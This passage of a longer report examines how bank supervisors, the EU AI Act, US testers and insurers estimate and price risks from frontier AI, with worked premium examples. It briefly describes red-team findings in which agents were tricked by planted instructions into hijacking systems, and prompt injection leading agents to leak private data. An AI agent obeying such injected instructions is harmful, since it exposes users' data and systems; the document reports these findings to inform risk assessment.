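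But "plausible" is a judgement about probability. A bank that prepares for the worst year in ten will spend much less than one that prepares for the worst year in two hundred, and the Bank's wording doesn't specify which a bank should do.

### What came of it

In the autumn, Sarah Breeden, who co-wrote the April letter, said that banks' core services need "bare metal" recovery options, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). These are systems entirely separate from a bank's main technology that can take over if an attacker disables it. The Bank of England then announced that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank and the FCA are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cyber guidance that would clarify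 existing rules without adding new ones.

The stress test is only partly due to AISI's evaluations. Bailey noted that the Bank had told Parliament on 1 April, before Mythos Preview, that it was working AI scenarios into its tests. By July he expected the tests to give more weight to many firms failing at once and to disruption that spreads through shared suppliers.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the committee said such incidents reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee pointed to the incidents as well as more sophisticated agents and open-weight models.

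AISI's results could be more useful in a stress test than in a general warning. A bank could test whether its staff would notice an intruder within the roughly 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, and how long it would take to restore payments if they didn't. The bank still wouldn't know how often such an attack will happen, but it would have a better idea of the cost.

### The European Union asks the developer

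Britain's financial authorities tell possible victims to prepare. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning harm on a large scale. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

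Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer describes how the harm could happen, gathers evidence that includes evaluations of the model, and estimates its probability and severity.

The code therefore calls for the figures missing from the British documents, but it lets developers choose how to express them. They may use a single word such as "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges in percentages and euros. If a developer gives a 1–5% annual chance of €1–10 billion in damage, the expected harm is between €10 million and €500 million a year. That range is wide, but it is more useful to an insurer than "unlikely" and "high", which two developers might use for very different risks.

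The developer also sets risk tiers. For the four risks above, the tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

The margin of error matters more when there are few test runs. Suppose a model reaches a developer's next cyber tier if it completes a particular simulated attack half the time, and it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The measured rate of 30% is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 65%. A cautious developer would either treat the model as having reached the tier or run more tests.

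If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risk again.

This approach is weak because the developer makes most of the choices, including where the tiers begin and how large the margin is. Developers may build estimates of probability and severity into their tiers, but the code requires only that tiers be defined by capabilities. A developer could therefore estimate a large expected harm and still find the risk acceptable because the model has not reached the relevant tier.

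The main check is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that receives developers' risk frameworks and their reports on each model. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand further information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from 2 August 2026.

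For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. The fine is for breaching a duty, so it does not put a price on the risk itself. A developer may be fined for withholding information about a fairly safe model, but may pay no fine if it follows the code honestly and still badly underestimates the risk.

### American evaluations without a regulator

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, can't license a model or fine its developer. Its results matter only if someone else acts on them.

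In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two security flaws. When the testers combined the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, about half of their attempts to take over the systems it could access succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Finding flaws that a developer can then fix is probably the most useful thing an evaluation can do, but the fixes make the results harder for an insurer to use. OpenAI's repair made the 50% success rate out of date almost as soon as CAISI reported it. An underwriter would learn more from the speed of the repair, because future flaws will also cost less if OpenAI fixes them in a day.

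The administration made more political use of CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025. It had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to assess Chinese models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The evaluation did not itself ban or restrict the models.

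An underwriter can use a relative figure like this, with care, but also needs to know what share of a client's expected losses comes from hijacked agents, which CAISI can't supply. If that share is 10% with an American model, and switching to DeepSeek really made hijackings 12 times as common, the client's total expected loss would rise to 2.1 times its old level (0.9 + 0.1 × 12). If the share is only 1%, the total would rise by 11%.

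CAISI also has an interest in the comparison, since the government wants American AI companies to succeed. The result may still be right, and other researchers can test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. But an insurer would want a similar result from an evaluator with no stake in the outcome.

### The forms an official price can take

| Form | What officials need to know | Example | Status |
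|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether a model has a particular ability | Risk tiers under the EU code | Adopted |
| Cost-benefit analysis | How likely a loss is, how large, and how much a measure would reduce it | The Bank's benchmark for bank capital | Adopted for bank capital; researchers propose it for frontier AI |
| Stress test | What a severe scenario would look like | The frontier AI scenario in the Bank's 2027 test | Announced |
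| Capital requirement | How large a loss firms should be able to absorb | The extra capital that British banks hold for downturns | Adopted, but not as a charge for frontier AI |
| Fine | How large a penalty will make firms obey | Up to 3% of turnover under the EU's AI Act | Adopted |

The Financial Policy Committee uses cost-benefit analysis when it has enough evidence. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee weighed the cost of more expensive borrowing against the benefit of fewer and milder financial crises, and judged that banks' main loss-absorbing capital should be around 13% of their risk-weighted assets. At the June meeting where it confirmed that figure, it also discussed frontier AI but produced no comparable analysis. Economists have many past banking crises to study, but no example of an AI-enabled attack stopping a country's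 payments.

The committee also kept the extra capital that banks hold for downturns at 2%, citing the state of household and company debt and banks' ability to keep lending. Its explanation didn't mention cyber risk. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank announced plans to lower capital requirements for more domestically focused lenders, on the same day that it warned about frontier AI.

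This may be consistent. Capital lets a bank survive losses, but it doesn't restart a payment system that an attacker has encrypted. A separate recovery system would help more in that case, and the Bank is considering whether to expect one for the most important services.

Requiring a control implies a price for the risk it reduces. If a recovery system costs £40 million a year and would halve the damage from a £4 billion outage, it is worth buying on expected loss alone only if the chance of an outage is at least 2% a year.

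### Thresholds or explicit estimates

Thresholds are attractive when estimates of probability differ widely. Suppose experts put the annual chance of a £10 billion attack anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. The expected loss is then between £10 million and £1 billion a year. A safeguard that prevents the attack and costs £100 million a year could cost ten times the expected loss or a tenth of it, and the experts may not agree on which before the model is released. They could agree much sooner on a threshold that requires the safeguard for any model able to take over a defended network.

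Thresholds also leave less room for manipulation after a test. A developer that wants to release a model can easily persuade itself that a probability is 0.5% rather than 2%, but it is harder to explain away 12 successes in 12 attempts.

The main objection to a threshold is that it hides how much weight the people who set it give to the harm. GovAI's bioterrorism scenario involves roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year, which GovAI in effect valued at $12 million each. If a safeguard would prevent all of those deaths at a cost of $50 billion a year, an official who rejected it would in effect be valuing each life at less than $5 million. The official would have to defend that figure if the decision relied on an explicit estimate, but could avoid mentioning it by setting the threshold at which the safeguard is required slightly above the model's level of ability.

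Capability thresholds can also lead developers to spend very different amounts per death prevented across different kinds of risk. One threshold might lead them to spend $1 million for each death they expect to prevent from biological weapons, and another $100 million for each death from attacks on hospitals. Moving money from preventing hospital attacks to preventing biological attacks would then save many more lives, but nobody could tell that from a list of capabilities.

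In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that developers first decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable. Their approach seems best while risk estimates remain so uncertain, provided that whoever sets a threshold also publishes the estimate behind it. Others could then see when new evidence has made the threshold too strict or too lax.

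### What insurance supervisors do

Insurers can lose money from cyberattacks on themselves or on their clients. The May statement addresses the first risk, treating insurers as firms that need to protect themselves. It also advised firms to consider whether they have appropriate insurance, but the Bank left that line out when it repeated most of the advice in July. Neither document covers how insurers should price the cyber policies they sell.

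For the second problem, supervisors mostly rely on tools that they developed for cyber insurance before the current models existed.

| Supervisor | Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises insurers | Expectations on cyber underwriting, 2017 | Insurers must identify and manage both stated and silent cyber cover | Adopted |
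| PRA | Insurance stress test, 2022 | Insurers estimated their losses from cyber scenarios as well as natural disasters | Completed |
| Lloyd's, the London insurance market | Notice on silent cyber cover, 2019 | Policies must say whether they cover or exclude cyber losses | Adopted, in stages from 2020 |
| Lloyd's | Realistic disaster scenarios | Its members report what specified disasters, including cyber ones, would cost them | Adopted |
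| NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators | Annual cyber insurance supplement | Insurers report their premiums, policies and claims | Adopted |
| EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority | Statement on silent cyber cover, 2022 | National supervisors should check that insurers understand what they have covered | Adopted |
| EIOPA | Methods for a cyber stress test, 2023 | Guidance on how to design such a test | Published as a method |

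Two of the better-known official documents on AI and insurance, the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin and EIOPA's 2025 opinion, cover how insurers use AI, for example to set premiums or decide claims. An insurer could comply fully with both without knowing how much it would lose if AI made ransomware twice as common. Breeden and Woods mention that the PRA co-chairs international work on AI guidance for insurance supervisors.

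Exposure reports are the simplest of the tools. Suppose an insurer has sold 5,000 cyber policies, each with a £2 million limit. It would pay at most £10 billion if every client made one full claim. A supervisor can add a scenario, such as an attack through shared software that hits 15% of the clients and costs the insurer 30% of each affected client's limit. The insurer would pay £450 million. If it has only £300 million available to absorb the loss, the supervisor has found a serious problem without estimating how likely the attack is.

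AISI's results could indirectly help a supervisor choose the 15% and the 30%. If models get better at attacking hardened networks, it is less reasonable to assume that the best-protected clients will escape. A supervisor could also ask insurers to rerun the scenario after a major release, much as Haigh advised organisations to redo their old risk analyses after Zero Energy.

Notices on silent cover improve the exposure figures. Before the Lloyd's notice, an insurer might have left a property policy out of its cyber total and then had to pay for a factory that burned down after a cyberattack. Clear wording reduces that uncertainty, whether the insurer includes or excludes the loss. But Lloyd's wrote the notice for cyber losses, and it fits some AI losses poorly. A policy that is clear about cyber losses may still leave it unclear whether it covers bad advice that an AI adviser gives a client's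 customers while every computer works as intended.

Only capital rules force an insurer to estimate a probability. In Britain and the EU, an insurer generally has to hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst year in 200. If it sells a lot of cyber cover, it needs some view of how bad that year would be, and therefore of how frontier AI affects those losses.

Suppose an insurer has a one-in-200 chance of losing more than £300 million to cyber claims in a year, and a one-in-400 chance of losing more than £420 million. If AI makes such losses twice as likely, the £420 million loss becomes the one-in-200 event. On cyber claims alone, the insurer needs another £120 million of capital. If its investors want a 10% annual return, that capital costs £12 million a year, which the insurer will try to recover through higher premiums.

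## How insurers price cover for AI errors and liability

Insurers often don't know that they have agreed to pay for AI losses, so they can't charge for them. Suppose an investment firm uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their pensions. The agent tells a customer that she can withdraw her savings tax-free. She does so, gets a large tax bill and sues the firm for $40,000.

None of the firm's insurance policies mentions AI. Its cyber insurer may refuse to pay because nobody broke into a computer. Its general liability policy mainly covers injuries and property damage. Its professional liability policy is the most likely to pay because it covers negligent advice, but the insurer may object that it agreed to cover only the firm's human advisers. If that objection fails, the insurer will have to cover a risk it didn't account for when it set the premium.

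### Affirmative, silent or excluded

Affirmative cover expressly includes losses caused by AI, and an exclusion expressly rules them out. The investment firm's cover is silent, meaning it does neither. Trout and colleagues, citing the broker Aon, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Because that exposure is spread across several kinds of policy, an insurer can't easily total it, and no single team gets much practice at pricing it.

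*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 new AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents.

| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
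| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The study gives a small start-up's new policy the same weight as the whole market for ordinary cyber insurance, so the 52.7% doesn't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. The coders also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even though the contract might not pay. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound.

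Cover varies by threat. Nine products affirmatively cover intellectual property infringement and eight cover hallucinations, which would include the false pension advice. None affirmatively covers "shadow AI", where employees use tools their employer hasn't approved. If one of the firm's advisers had passed on the same wrong answer from an unapproved chatbot, the firm would have found it much harder to buy cover for the mistake.

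Insurers don't seem to focus on the threats that cause the most recorded incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, although the incident records contain no cases of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may be drawn to drift because they can define and measure it in a contract. Incident databases may also miss drift, since a slow decline rarely makes the news.

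### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. These exclusions remove cover for losses "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Some insurers have filed their own versions. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80% of these AI exclusion forms.

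The standard definition treats a chatbot that drafts emails the same as an agent that moves money. The phrase "arising out of" could also make the exclusion much broader. If a restaurant's AI-written menu leaves out peanuts and a customer has an allergic reaction, the insurer could blame the AI, while the restaurant could blame the employee who failed to check the menu. Leung and colleagues coded the standard wording as excluding only three of the 55 threats because they counted only those it directly captures, but they expect it to exclude more in practice.

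The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion, which they coded as removing cover for 39 threats. It applies to professional liability, among other lines, so it could leave the investment firm with no cover for the pension claim. The standard exclusion would make little difference to that claim, because it applies to general liability policies.

An exclusion makes clear what a policy doesn't cover, but unless the premium falls, the client pays the same for less cover. The head of AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re expects clients to start buying back the cover they have lost. Trout and colleagues describe the affirmative policies now available as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

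### Three insurers that use tests

| | Munich Re's aiSure | Armilla | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Backs a developer's guarantee of performance | Liability policy, and a separate product warranty | Liability policy for AI agents |
| Started | 2018 | April 2025 (liability policy) | July 2025 |
| Reported limit | Set for each guarantee | $25 million (liability policy) | $50 million |
| Threats coded as covered, out of 55 | 12 | 30 (liability policy) | 44 |

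Under Munich Re's aiSure, a payout can depend on a test of the AI's performance. Suppose a software company guarantees a bank that its product will catch at least 95% of fraudulent payments each month, and promises $100,000 for any month in which it doesn't. Munich Re would cover what the company owes. If the monthly catch rate has averaged 97% and usually stays within a percentage point of that, an insurer might estimate a 2.3% chance of a shortfall in any month, for an expected loss of about $27,000 a year. But this estimate doesn't account for drift, the risk that performance will stop varying as it did before.

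Liability cover is hard to price partly because the insurer has to predict how many customers will notice an error, sue and win. A guarantee like this avoids that problem because the measured shortfall itself triggers the payment. However, it is narrower than liability cover. The bank's guarantee wouldn't pay out if the product caught 97% of fraud but wrongly accused a customer of theft.

AIUC links its policy to certification against AIUC-1, which requires clients to reach set scores in quarterly performance tests. Quarterly tests could catch a deterioration that an annual test would miss, but the insurer would still have to decide how much a better score should reduce the premium. Armilla draws on published catalogues of AI security threats when pricing its product warranty, according to Leung and colleagues. A catalogue can help an underwriter decide what to test, but it doesn't give the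 probability of a loss.

Leung and colleagues report that aiSure's premium rises with the volume of use, but they give no rates for any of the three insurers. They also found that none of the affirmative products has a published loss triangle, the table actuaries use to track how the claims from each year develop. Without data on prices and claims, an outsider can't check whether clients with better test results pay less, or whether their claims would justify a lower premium.

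### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for pricing an AI agent:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Many of the report's authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Besides AIUC's own staff, they include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, the risk modeller Moody's, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI. The report recommends more testing, more risk modelling and closer partnerships with developers, all of which would bring business to some of these companies. Not every author endorses every claim in it. Still, the formula is useful because it shows where each kind of evidence would enter the price calculation.

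The first three terms give the expected loss. An insurer can estimate severity from past AI incidents or from similar human mistakes, since bad pension advice costs the customer about the same whether a person or an AI gives it. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, helps insurers estimate the largest losses. If testers can trick the pension agent into revealing every customer's records, the insurer knows that a very large claim is possible. If they can't, Trout and colleagues would treat the worst losses as less likely. That seems reasonable, but a more skilled attacker may still succeed.

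Trout and colleagues propose using performance tests, in place of a loss record, to estimate the probability of a loss. They consider public benchmarks useful for initially sorting clients and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular system. For a system with several agents, they also suggest corrupting one agent's output to see whether the others catch the mistake or repeat it.

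Exposure is how much the client uses the system. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue or staff numbers, but two firms of the same size may use AI very differently. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count requests to the model directly, using data the developer or cloud provider could supply, much as a device in a car reports how far its owner drives.

The next two terms are forms of feature rating, which raises or lowers the premium based on features of the system and its setting. Property insurers already do this in wildfire-prone areas, where they consider the slope of the land, the wind, nearby brush and the building's materials. For an AI agent, an underwriter might consider how much it can do without human approval and how well it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

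Insurers can usefully check whether the agent can read untrusted material, see private data, and either communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An attacker who can exploit all three abilities could tell the agent to send private data out. The pension agent reads customers' messages and sees their accounts, so the firm could reduce this danger by preventing it from sending emails. Leung and colleagues found no sign that insurers price this combination directly in current products.

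Discounts for safeguards can be substantial in other markets. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers discount premiums by up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. The sector term accounts for the consequences of an error, which are usually worse in finance than in, for example, managing a shop's stock.

Unless the policy excludes failures of a shared model provider, the insurer adds an accumulation loading because one cause could produce claims from many clients. Dividing by one minus the profit margin leaves the insurer with the intended share of the premium as profit.

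### The pension agent's premium

In this invented case, the agent handles five million customer interactions a year. Testers run 10,000 realistic conversations and find two serious errors. The underwriter assumes that one error in 1,000 becomes a claim and that the average claim costs $40,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year | 5,000,000 × 2 ÷ 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims in a year | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 1 |
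| Expected loss | 1 × $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Good safeguards | × 0.85 | $34,000 |
| Financial sector | × 1.5 | $51,000 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.2 | $61,200 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.9 | $68,000 |

Two errors are very few to base a price on. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 errors per 10,000 conversations. With everything else fixed, the premium could be anywhere from about $8,200 to $246,000. If the true rate were at the top of the interval, an insurer charging $68,000 would expect to pay about $145,000 a year in claims, even before the three adjustments.

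If testers ran 500,000 conversations and found 100 errors, the error rate would be the same, but the premium's range would narrow to roughly $55,000–$83,000. If each conversation cost 10 cents to run and check, though, the tests would cost $50,000, most of a year's premium. The insurer could instead check a sample of the agent's real conversations after the policy begins and adjust the price at renewal.

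The safeguard discount may also count the same thing twice. If the testers left the agent's filters on, the two errors got past those filters, and the measured rate already reflects the filters' effect. The discount should then cover only safeguards the test missed, such as staff who quickly correct mistakes. The sector factor may also double count, because the $40,000 average may already come from claims against financial firms. If both adjustments are redundant, the premium falls to $53,300.

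The severity figure also has to match the policy's terms. Suppose nine claims in ten cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $310,000, so the average is still $40,000. If the client pays the first $10,000 of each claim and the insurer pays at most $100,000, the insurer pays nothing on the small claims and $100,000 on the large one. Its average cost per claim is $10,000, and the premium falls from $68,000 to $17,000. The total expected loss hasn't changed, and the client bears the other three-quarters of it.

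### How many errors become claims?

The least certain figure in the example is the share of errors that become claims, assumed to be one in 1,000. Performance tests measure errors, but most errors never lead to a claim. The customer may ignore the answer, lose nothing, or accept an apology. If one error in 10,000 became a claim, the premium would be $6,800. If one in 100 did, it would be $680,000. That range is much wider than the one that results from the small number of errors, and more testing wouldn't narrow it.

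No one appears to have published an estimate of this ratio for AI systems. An insurer could calculate it from its claims and its clients' error records, but published claims data are too sparse for anyone else to do so.

Medicine offers a rough comparison. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, estimated the cost of a diagnostic error from malpractice lawsuits. They assumed that doctors face one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, and that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. A diagnostic error then has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of leading to a lawsuit:

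(2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/1,500

If 1 in 1,500 errors leads to a lawsuit payout averaging $500,000, each error costs an average of about $333 in lawsuits. Zellinger and Thomson also give a figure of about $1,000, which doesn't match their calculation. Using the 1 in 1,500 rate for the pension agent would reduce its premium to about $45,300.

But insurers have little reason to expect the same ratio for pensions. Patients may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas a tax bill alerted the pension customer to the error. The chatbot's written record may make her case easier to prove, and if the chatbot gave thousands of people the same wrong answer, a lawyer could combine their claims.

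### Expenses and bad years

The formula has no term for expenses such as claims handling and commissions, so an insurer that used it as written would charge too little. If these expenses take 25% of the pension agent's premium, the insurer must divide $61,200 by 0.65 instead of 0.9, and the premium rises to about $94,200. Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic, so they may expect insurers to add expenses themselves.

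Fixed costs affect small clients most. If the insurer's only expense is $20,000 for testing and it adds this to the price, the pension agent's premium rises by a third, to about $90,200. The premium for a firm with a tenth of the interactions rises from $6,800 to about $29,000. This is one reason Trout and colleagues want to automate tests and get usage data from developers.

The simulated insurer in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) builds its price from expected loss, a charge for losses under stress, and expenses. The formula by Trout and colleagues has no separate charge for a single client's worst losses, since its accumulation loading is for losses shared among clients.

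*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes charging for the risk of rare, large losses by adding a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to the expected loss. For example, two firms might each have an expected loss of $40,000 a year. The first loses $40,000 every year, while the second has a 1% chance of losing $4 million and otherwise loses nothing. In the worst 5% of years, the average loss is $40,000 for the first firm and $800,000 for the second. If the insurer adds 5% of that average to the expected loss, the first firm pays $42,000 and the second pays $80,000.

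### One model, many deployments

Looking up the public score of the model behind the pension agent wouldn't save an underwriter much of this work. The same model may also draft a law firm's letters and approve a shop's refunds, and its score would be the same in all three cases even though the likely claims are very different.

Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the authority a client gives an AI system should be one of the main factors in the price of cover. A model that drafts payments for an employee to approve can cause a loss only if the employee misses the mistake. If the same model can send payments itself, it can cause the loss directly, and perhaps repeat it hundreds of times before anyone notices. The added authority raises both the frequency and the severity of losses, even though the model's evaluation score stays the same.

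Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for customers with different amounts at stake to measure how much an insurer loses by pricing the product alone. When every customer using the same product paid the same price, that price was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. When the price also used information about the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions, the average error fell to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000–$20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

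This illustrates how a single price can fail. Customers with little at stake would leave, and the insurer would keep the ones it undercharges. But the $569 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers assigned the losses using written rules that drew on much the same information as the more detailed price. Real losses won't follow the rules so closely.

On 5,000 real records of coding agents, their risk score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A more complex model that they trained on the agents' actions did so about 68% of the time. An underwriter could learn something from either, but individual failures remained hard to predict even with a full record of what the agent did.

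### Can tests replace a loss history?

Trout and colleagues argue that tests, unlike claims data, are available now, measure the client's own system instead of an industry average, and measure the current version of that system. If the investment firm replaced its agent last month, a new test could show within days how often the replacement makes mistakes.

Zhu says cyber insurance developed through scenarios, exposure estimates and catastrophe models before insurers had extensive claims data, and he thinks insurance for AI agents will probably develop in a similar way. He cautions, however, that developers' evaluations are not actuarial loss experience. They provide evidence of how a loss might happen, such as an agent obeying a malicious instruction, but don't measure how often it happens to paying clients.

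If the test found no errors, the formula would give the pension agent a premium of zero. But after 10,000 conversations without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per 10,000, the top of the 95% interval, which would justify a premium of about $125,000.

When data is thin, actuaries usually blend a client's own results with those of similar clients, and they call the weight given to the client's own results "credibility." Suppose the pension agent's test found two errors per 10,000 conversations, comparable agents make five, and the underwriter gives the test a weight of 40%. The blended rate is 3.8 errors (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5), and the premium is $129,200. The method avoids a price of zero when a client's test finds no errors, but someone has to collect results from enough comparable agents, using the same definition of an error. A common testing standard would help more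 with that than another set of tests designed for one client.

The number of claims can also change even if the AI system doesn't. If a court makes it easier to sue over automated advice, one error in 500 might lead to a claim instead of one in 1,000. The expected loss would immediately double for every client affected by the ruling. Insurers couldn't have predicted the ruling from any performance test or from loss history, but loss history would start to show the extra claims.

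The system may also change during the policy. If an update halfway through the year doubled the pension agent's error rate, the right premium would have been $102,000. Quarterly tests would reveal the change, but the insurer could respond before renewal only if the contract allowed it to change the premium or required the client to fix the problem.

These objections are mostly reasons to use tests and claims data for different purposes. Tests are best for estimating how often a particular system makes mistakes, but only claims data show directly how often customers demand money for those mistakes and how much they get. An insurer that starts with tests therefore needs to record both errors and claims from its first policies, or it will still be guessing the ratio between them several years later.

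### What the incident-to-usage index can show

AIUC's index of AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. It divides an incident average by a usage average, each set to 1 in 2023, so it shows how incident frequency has changed but not the frequency itself. The incident average uses public incident reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. The usage average combines numbers of users, messages, tokens and business spending on AI models, with double weight on spending. By 2025 the incident average had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage average to 19.3 times.

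The direction of the trend doesn't depend much on which data AIUC chose. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio of incidents to usage 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and the ratio fell in all but one case. They attribute the exception to missing data for 2023. But leaving out a source or two doesn't correct a bias that most of the sources share. Journalists may stop reporting AI mistakes as they become familiar, and businesses have good reasons not to disclose theirs. Lawsuits also take time to be filed, so mistakes made in 2025 may not appear in the data until later.

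A comparison within one company gives a reason not to rely on the 80% figure. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's actions against harmful content rose 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding harmful content, in which case the true rate fell by more. The comparison also covers only one year.

The index can't supply the probability in the pricing formula because it gives a change from 2023 without the 2023 rate, and it mixes actual harm with attempts that a developer stopped. It also doesn't measure the cost of incidents. Most of its usage data comes from consumers, whereas the insurer wants data on a business's agent.

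It does support charging by use, since businesses' use of AI can grow fast enough that their total losses rise even as the technology becomes safer. On average, usage in the index grew about 4.4-fold each year and incidents per unit of use fell by 56%. If the pension agent followed both trends for a year, it would handle about 22 million interactions with 0.89 errors per 10,000, and its premium would rise to about $132,000. An insurer that updated the error rate but still assumed five million interactions would charge about $30,000.

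## How cyber insurers reprice after a model release

When a new model comes out, a hospital's cyber insurer has no equivalent of the pension firm's agent to test, because the hospital may use no AI and the danger comes from criminals who do. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, cyber insurers had to decide whether attacks would become more frequent, more expensive or faster. They could then rerun their catastrophe models with the new assumptions and change their prices, terms or own reinsurance.

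Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in cyber premiums. It expects 1,000 ordinary claims averaging $50,000, plus an average of $2.8 million a year from rare events that hit many clients at once. Its expected loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums) is about 53%. *Best's Market Segment Report* (AM Best, 2026) gives the same figure for the American cyber market in 2025. If expenses take another 30% of premiums, the insurer keeps about $17 million.

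### Frequency, severity and time to exploit

The first two assumptions are mostly judgement. Snape reports in *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* that Trevor Jones, an insurance consultant at West Monroe, expects claims to become more frequent before they become more severe, because more known flaws give attackers more ways in. If the insurer assumes 20% more claims, each costing 5% more, ordinary claims rise from $50 million to $63 million.

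Time to exploit, the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack, is easier to measure. *After Mythos*, by Hoffman and Uddagiri, cites estimates by Google's security firm Mandiant that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to roughly zero by 2024 and minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means attacks typically begin before a fix exists. The table shows how long two clients would be exposed to each flaw if attackers always struck at the average time and the software's maker published a fix on the day of disclosure.

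| Average time to exploit | Client that installs fixes in 20 days | Client that installs fixes in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days (2018) | 0 days | 0 days |
| 0 days (2024) | 20 days | 5 days |
| −7 days (2025) | 27 days | 12 days |

By 2025, even a client that installed every fix immediately would have been exposed for a week. The slow client's exposure was four times the fast client's in 2024, but only 2.25 times in 2025. An insurer that discounts premiums for fast repairs might need to shrink the discount, although the slow client is still exposed for 15 days longer. Hoffman and Uddagiri treat repair speed as one of the best predictors of loss. They work for Bitsight, which sells security data, and Moody's, which sells risk models, so they have an interest in insurers wanting both products.

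This entire decline came before Mythos Preview, so an insurer with current assumptions would already have allowed for it and shouldn't count it again. The model might, however, change the share of flaws that attackers can use. Software makers and researchers disclose more than 40,000 flaws a year, and attackers ever use only a low single-digit percentage of them. If that share rose from 2% to 3% of 40,000 flaws, the number in use would rise from 800 to 1,200.

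### Turning up the frequency setting

A cyber catastrophe model contains a list of possible events, such as an attack through widely used software. Each event has a yearly rate and an estimated cost to the insurer. The model simulates many thousands of years to see how often losses add up to a large total, and it has a frequency setting that raises the events' yearly rates.

*Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), by the modelling firm CyberCube, points to the "High" setting in the firm's own model, which is for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers worry less about causing visible disruption. CyberCube thought both might now be true but did not say how much the setting raises losses. In the invented model below, the setting doubles every rate.

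| Cost of the event | Events per 1,000 years, normal | Events per 1,000 years, high | Expected annual loss, normal | Expected annual loss, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
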